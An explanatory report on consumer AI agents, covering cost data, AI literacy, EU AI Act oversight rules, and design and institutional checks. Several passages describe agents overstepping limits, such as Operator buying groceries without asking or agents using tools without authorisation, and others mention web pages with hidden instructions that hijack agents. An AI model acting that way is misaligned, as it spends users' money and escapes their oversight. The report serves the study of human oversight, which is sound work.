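No regulator appears to publish a total for what AI agents have cost consumers. Most documented cases are single incidents, and many involve small losses. In February 2025, for example, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. Moffatt lost C$650.88. Nama does not report how many OpenClaw users lost cryptocurrency or how much they lost.

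Existing survey figures tend to count attacks instead of losses. Nama cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack using prompts. Those attacks may have cost anywhere from nothing to a great deal.

Data on the time people spend correcting AI errors come mainly from offices. In 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't good enough to use. About 40% had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. A survey the software company Workday published in January 2026 found that employees lost nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI to correcting and redoing its output.

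Both figures rely on people's own estimates, and both companies sell services to employers. The figures also cover AI at work in general, so they don't measure how long a traveller spends undoing an agent's booking. But workslop has the same mismatch as agentic literacy debt, since the employee who generates it saves time and the colleague who receives it has to fix it.

Time also helps explain why small losses rarely appear in records. If disputing a $31 grocery order takes two hours, someone who values her time at $20 an hour would spend $40 worth of time to recover $31. She will sensibly give up, and the provider will bear none of the loss. A thousand such errors would cost users $31,000 and produce no complaints.

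Better figures could come from the card networks. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that let agents make payments to register with it and keep details of each transaction. If Visa published how often customers dispute those purchases and who ends up paying, researchers could compare the cost of agents' errors with the cost of errors in ordinary online shopping. The figures would still leave out users who paid for the wrong thing and never noticed.

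## What training, design and institutions can do about the gap

Compensation comes after an agent has caused harm, and many people never claim it. Preventing the harm requires teaching people to supervise agents, building agents that are easier to supervise, or doing some of the supervising on people's behalf.

### Six skills for people who delegate

Nama lists six competencies that people need once agents act for them. The table shows how each one applies to the wedding guest and what she would need from other people to use it.

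| Competency | What the guest would have to know or do | What she would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Know what she allows when she connects her email and her card | Settings that list the actions each permission covers |
| Oversight | Set limits, follow the work and step in | A display that shows the arrival time, and time to react |
| Attributing responsibility | Know who answers for a wrong booking | Settled law |
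| Awareness of attacks | Know that a web page can carry instructions that hijack her agent | A product that resists such attacks |
| Informed consent | Know when an agent, not a person, is dealing with her | Disclosure by the airline or insurer |
| Calibrated trust | Trust the agent neither too much nor too little | Figures on how often it fails at such tasks |

The last column shows the limits of what teaching can achieve. The guest can't learn from a course who must reimburse her for a wrong booking while payment lawyers still disagree about it. But lessons could change some of what she does. If she learns that a public post can hijack an agent, she may decide not to give her card details to an agent that reads such posts.

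Nama accepts that education alone can't resolve the risks, and leaves the skill levels people should reach to a companion paper. For now the list is a course outline, with no evidence that the course would work.

### Schools and the pace of change

Schools have more guidance to draw on than adults do. In June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission published the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners* lists its four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Managing AI comes closest to what Nama means by delegation. The framework is a reference for writing curricula and planning lessons, so no school has to adopt it.

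Nama doubts that such efforts can keep up, because agents change within months while national curriculum updates typically take five to seven years, a figure the paper gives without a source. The framework itself was developed faster. The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) describes a draft in May 2025, comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, and a final version 13 months later. But OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode two months after the draft and launched dots three months after the final version. Countries still have to write the framework into their curricula and train teachers.

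Universities can act sooner. Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive AI Literacy* that Ohio State already requires AI throughout its curricula. They worry that courses like these focus on operating AI tools and neglect questioning them.

So five to seven years may be realistic for a national curriculum, but some teaching can happen sooner. The delay also matters less for lessons that last. Instructions for one company's settings menu might be useless in a year, while the advice to give an agent the narrowest access that will do the job should hold for much longer.

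Nama would also like agents to do some of the teaching, through simulated tasks or a short lesson when a risk arises. This could reach adults who will never take a course. But the company that wrote the lesson might also profit from quick approvals, so someone else would have to check whether the lesson made users more careful.

### What happened when researchers tried teaching

Most of the trials that measured behaviour studied people taking advice from an AI, and their results are mixed. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time, and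 the text made no significant difference. Those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions, so it seems to have made them more wary of ChatGPT without helping them tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better result, in which an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two trials used different lessons and tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Together they suggest that a lesson's content and form matter, and that explaining how a chatbot works may not be enough.

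Teaching may also help some people more than others. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people short tutorials before they made decisions with a machine-learning model. The tutorials reduced over-reliance on the model in unfamiliar kinds of cases, but mainly among people already good at the task. If training for agents worked the same way, it would help beginners least, and they also fixed the fewest silent defects in the programming experiment.

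Trials that measure confidence are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 adults played the part of a language model in training, and another 133 formed a control group. The first group then rated its AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher, a sizeable gain. But self-ratings correlate only very weakly with knowledge, so this doesn't establish that the role-play taught people much.

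Practice with feedback looks more promising than explanation. In the programming experiment, which had no comparison group, people fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar workplace practice that they call canaries. A company plants known errors in an agent's output and checks whether users catch them. It can then give users who miss one a break, a different task or more training.

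A consumer agent could do the same by occasionally proposing a lounge pass the user didn't request, then revealing the test before spending any money. Users might find this irritating or even deceptive, so they should at least be able to turn it off.

### Whom companies have to train

Since February 2025, EU law has required some AI training. Under the original text, on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf.

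Nama describes this as a duty towards the people AI systems affect, but the wording is narrower. An insurer, for example, has to train its claims handlers and contractors but doesn't have to teach claimants anything. When it plans the training, it must consider the people on whom it will use the system, so a course might cover what a wrong refusal does to a sick claimant.

The misreading is understandable because the AI Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons. But Article 4, not the definition, determines who has to promote AI literacy and among whom. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes both passages.

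Article 4 doesn't cover the wedding guest either. She isn't using her agent on OpenAI's behalf, and someone who uses AI for personal purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

In July 2026 the EU weakened companies' AI literacy duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies only have to "support the development" of AI literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. The Commission and national governments must help companies comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

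A company could comply with the law by running a course that changes nobody's behaviour. The Bundesnetzagentur says the law requires no certificate or standard training. It still advises companies to keep records, because poor AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. An insurance claimant might then benefit indirectly, by showing in court that the insurer had never trained the person who approved the refusal of her claim.

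### A right to effective oversight, postponed

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and override it. These requirements closely resemble the four conditions that Passi and Singh set out.

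The amendments that delay the right to an explanation until December 2027 also delay Article 14 until then for systems on the Act's list, such as credit scoring. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 14 would have started to cover those systems. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

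The delay has not satisfied critics who find the Act too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly provided more time.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will protect people unevenly. It should help a loan applicant if the bank's reviewer can spot a mistake in her file, but it gives her no oversight powers. A personal shopping agent will usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

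The article also leaves much of the work of countering automation bias to developers. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn a bank's reviewers about over-reliance, but the bank decides how much time they have for each file.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable

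A more fundamental criticism is that such rules can do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though research suggests they mostly can't. Green concludes that having an overseer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shields the officials who adopted it from blame.

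Green would put the main check before adoption. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Utah's prescription pilot illustrates the concern. The state defended it by citing a doctor's review that most later renewals won't get. Green's process would have required Utah to defend the later phases in public before signing the agreement.

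One reply is that human oversight works under the right conditions, and that rules should require them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer may lack self-control. A clinician whose employer earns a share of the savings from each denial may have power and information but face pressure not to use them.

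Other defenders expect less of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one safety layer among several, often spread across people and organisations, and accepts that it can't address every risk. On this view, Green is right that an overseer doesn't make a bad system safe, but removing the overseer could make the system worse.

Michigan's unemployment agency was wrong less often in its fraud findings when a person had played some part, but 44% of those findings were still wrong. People may have prevented some errors, or they may have handled easier cases. A person's involvement shouldn't excuse the errors that remained.

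These replies narrow the disagreement to who has to prove that oversight works, and when. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that such proof is difficult. A regulator could use a checklist, which is cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work. Or it could test real reviewers on real tasks, which is expensive and has to be repeated when the system or the job changes. Planting errors for reviewers to find would make this testing cheaper. If a bank's reviewers caught only 10 of 100 planted wrong refusals, the bank could hardly call its oversight effective, even if its paperwork were complete.

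Green's proposal is also limited to government agencies. A company can launch a shopping agent without approval from any public body.

### Pauses that make people think

Better design would help people who never take a course. Passi and Singh argue that agents need deliberate points of friction, where the user can inspect the work before a small error grows. Mitchell and colleagues describe several kinds of friction.

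With pre-commitment, the user records her own view before she sees the agent's suggestion. The agent could ask the wedding guest for the latest acceptable arrival time before showing any fares. With action gating, the agent needs explicit confirmation before a consequential step and may have to present alternatives. The guest would choose between landing at ten for $395 and landing at two for $380, instead of just approving one flight. A reasoning probe is a question at a risky moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

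*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested some of these ideas with people who used an AI's suggestions to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

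A pause can also make people reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of changing how a language model presented its advice to 400 people, who first answered each question alone. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some cases people became more confident after choosing wrongly.

The most useful pauses for an agent are probably those that collect information it lacks. If the agent asks the guest what time she needs to arrive, it can check every fare against her answer, even if she stops paying attention. A general warning to be careful depends on her attention at every step. Neither experiment tested agents that act, so this is an inference from how the designs work.

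The poor ratings create a commercial problem because, if users prefer an agent that never interrupts, a company that adds useful pauses may lose them to a competitor. Passi and Singh also observe that the market rewards completing tasks seamlessly over producing work that users can inspect.

### Reviewing plans, reading records and undoing actions

Agents can interrupt less if users review several steps together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then presents all its changes at once. Passi and Singh recommend that users also revise the plan before the agent starts. The agent's plan for the guest might read "find Saturday flights, pick the cheapest under $400, book it". She could then notice that it doesn't mention the ceremony.

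*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people, who used simulated agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part in carrying it out. But users readily trusted plans that only looked plausible, so they still need a check before the agent pays, even after they have approved a plan.

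After an agent finishes a task, users need a record they can read. Developers keep detailed logs, but design them for finding bugs. Passi and Singh would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. An expert with a high-stakes task might get the full trace, while a beginner might get alerts and a short summary.

The evidence for such records is weak so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer record, but it repeated the agent's own claims and didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw log, which would address this problem if someone other than the agent did the checking.

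Records should also make it easier to check a result than to trust it blindly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when people could understand them easily. For the guest, one line showing the arrival time beside the ceremony's start time would probably be more useful than a page about how the agent compared airlines.

Undoing a mistake requires less foresight than preventing it. An agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or make a room reservation that the user can cancel. Nama complains that agents by default carry out irreversible actions and report them afterwards. Under the opposite default, agents would ask first, but only before steps the user can't undo.

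Sometimes the law has to make an action reversible. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to let customers cancel within that time without penalty, if they book at least a week before departure. The guest would have a day to notice the wrong arrival time if she could cancel her ticket, but without an alert she might not look until the deadline had passed. Some actions can't be reversed, such as an agent sending a private document to a thief.

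Mitchell and colleagues present their list as a starting point and ask other researchers to test it. An employer would also have to arrange several of their ideas, such as scheduled breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from an approval, whereas someone shopping at home has no colleague to take over when she gets tired.

### Outside access to the evidence

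Some institutions can demand an airline's internal test results, although an individual can't. Passi and Singh want deployers to make access to logs and independent assessment a condition of buying an agent, so that neither depends on the developer's goodwill after a failure. They also want each deployer to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or overrule it. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a florist probably can't, and a consumer has to accept the terms offered.

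A regulator can obtain evidence on behalf of the public. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain its AI systems. The Office can also appoint independent auditors and impose penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate, of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It supervises, among others, companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, as the makers of several of the best-known agents do.

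These powers offer limited help to people harmed by an agent. The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so they can't count on it for their own claims. The Office also has fewer duties to enforce until the high-risk rules apply. However, the amendments let national equality bodies request documents through the authorities that supervise AI products, which could help establish whether a bank's agent treats applicants from one neighbourhood worse than others.

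From December 2027, if a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must also tell that company about the system's known limitations and ways it fails. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

### Reporting failures and testing products

Incident reports would help others learn from one person's bad experience. Passi and Singh would have organisations report security breaches and also any case in which an agent uses a tool without authorisation or gets an acceptable result by an unacceptable method.

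Reports are much more useful when they include the number of tasks the agent performed. Fifty unwanted purchases is a rate of 1% if a company's agent made 5,000 purchases, but 0.001% if it made 5 million. Without the total, a careful company with many customers could look worse than a careless one with few.

Consumer organisations could also test agents before anyone complains. Visa's trial of 22 shopping agents took 330 shopping trips, and an organisation that already tests washing machines could manage a trial of that size. On some trips, it could include an unwanted extra or a web page with hidden instructions, then publish how each agent behaved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that ordinary users can't interpret scores on technical benchmarks and suggests simple summaries of expected performance. A consumer organisation could report, for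 example, that an agent bought the wrong item on three of 15 trips.

Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations in the EU that meet the legal criteria have also been able to bring collective actions in court over breaches of the AI Act. They can do so only for breaches of rules that already apply.

### Agents that check other agents

A second agent could also protect the user. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would watch how a person works with her agent and warn her when her attention seems to slip. An automated reviewer, like the one that outperformed people in Anthropic's coding experiment, instead judges the first agent's actions.

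The benefit of having one agent review another depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer catches 89% of them, about two get through. If the reviewer instead misses ten of those mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spots, and catches 89% of the other ten, about 11 get through. Two agents built on the same model may well share blind spots, so a reviewer from another developer could be safer even if it were slightly less accurate.

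The reviewer also needs information about what its user wants. With the ceremony's start time, it could reject the two o'clock flight, but the guest would have to give a second company access to her plans. The reviewer should also serve her interests, and one supplied by a shop or by the agent's own developer may put other interests first. If good reviewers cost extra, people with little money will have the least protection.

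### Equipping people or moving the duty

These proposals reflect a dispute about who should do the work. Tadimalla and colleagues argue for equipping individuals. They define human agency as the capacity for intentional, critical and responsible choice, which includes choosing not to use AI. They argue that people without it become naive users who accept whatever AI produces, or reject or promote AI without thinking. They also see AI literacy as part of citizenship, because people who don't understand AI can't take part in deciding how society should use it.

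Passi and Singh object to making users responsible for supervising systems that were not designed to be supervised. Developers decide what a user can see and control, and deployers decide how much time and authority a reviewer gets. A better default setting can also protect millions of people, including those who would never attend a lesson.

The two sides overlap. Tadimalla and colleagues also call for oversight councils, disclosure and ways to contest automated decisions. Passi and Singh still consider users necessary. Nama, who writes about literacy, calls on engineers to recognise that people form habits from their default settings, whether or not the engineers intend it.

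Opinions differ over what to do first, and the answer depends on the kind of mistake. Teaching users to watch more closely would achieve little when they can't see an instruction hidden in an email or stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Developers and deployers should handle those risks. But developers don't know that a user is going to a wedding that starts at noon, or whether she would pay $40 to avoid a connection at five in the morning. The user has to supply that information. Teaching users to state their deadlines and designing agents to ask for them would both help.

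Moving the duty to companies has drawbacks too. Companies might block useful actions to protect themselves, and fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, which is why the EU softened Article 4. Regulators would also have to check whether companies were meeting the duty. But training users has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because a company that has taught them about the risks can more easily blame them when something goes wrong.

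The argument for equipping individuals is weakest for people whom an agent makes decisions about. An insurance claimant can learn to ask for reasons and to appeal, but she can't set the agent's permissions, read its logs or slow it down. Article 4 doesn't require the insurer to teach her anything, and most of the design proposals improve screens she will never see.
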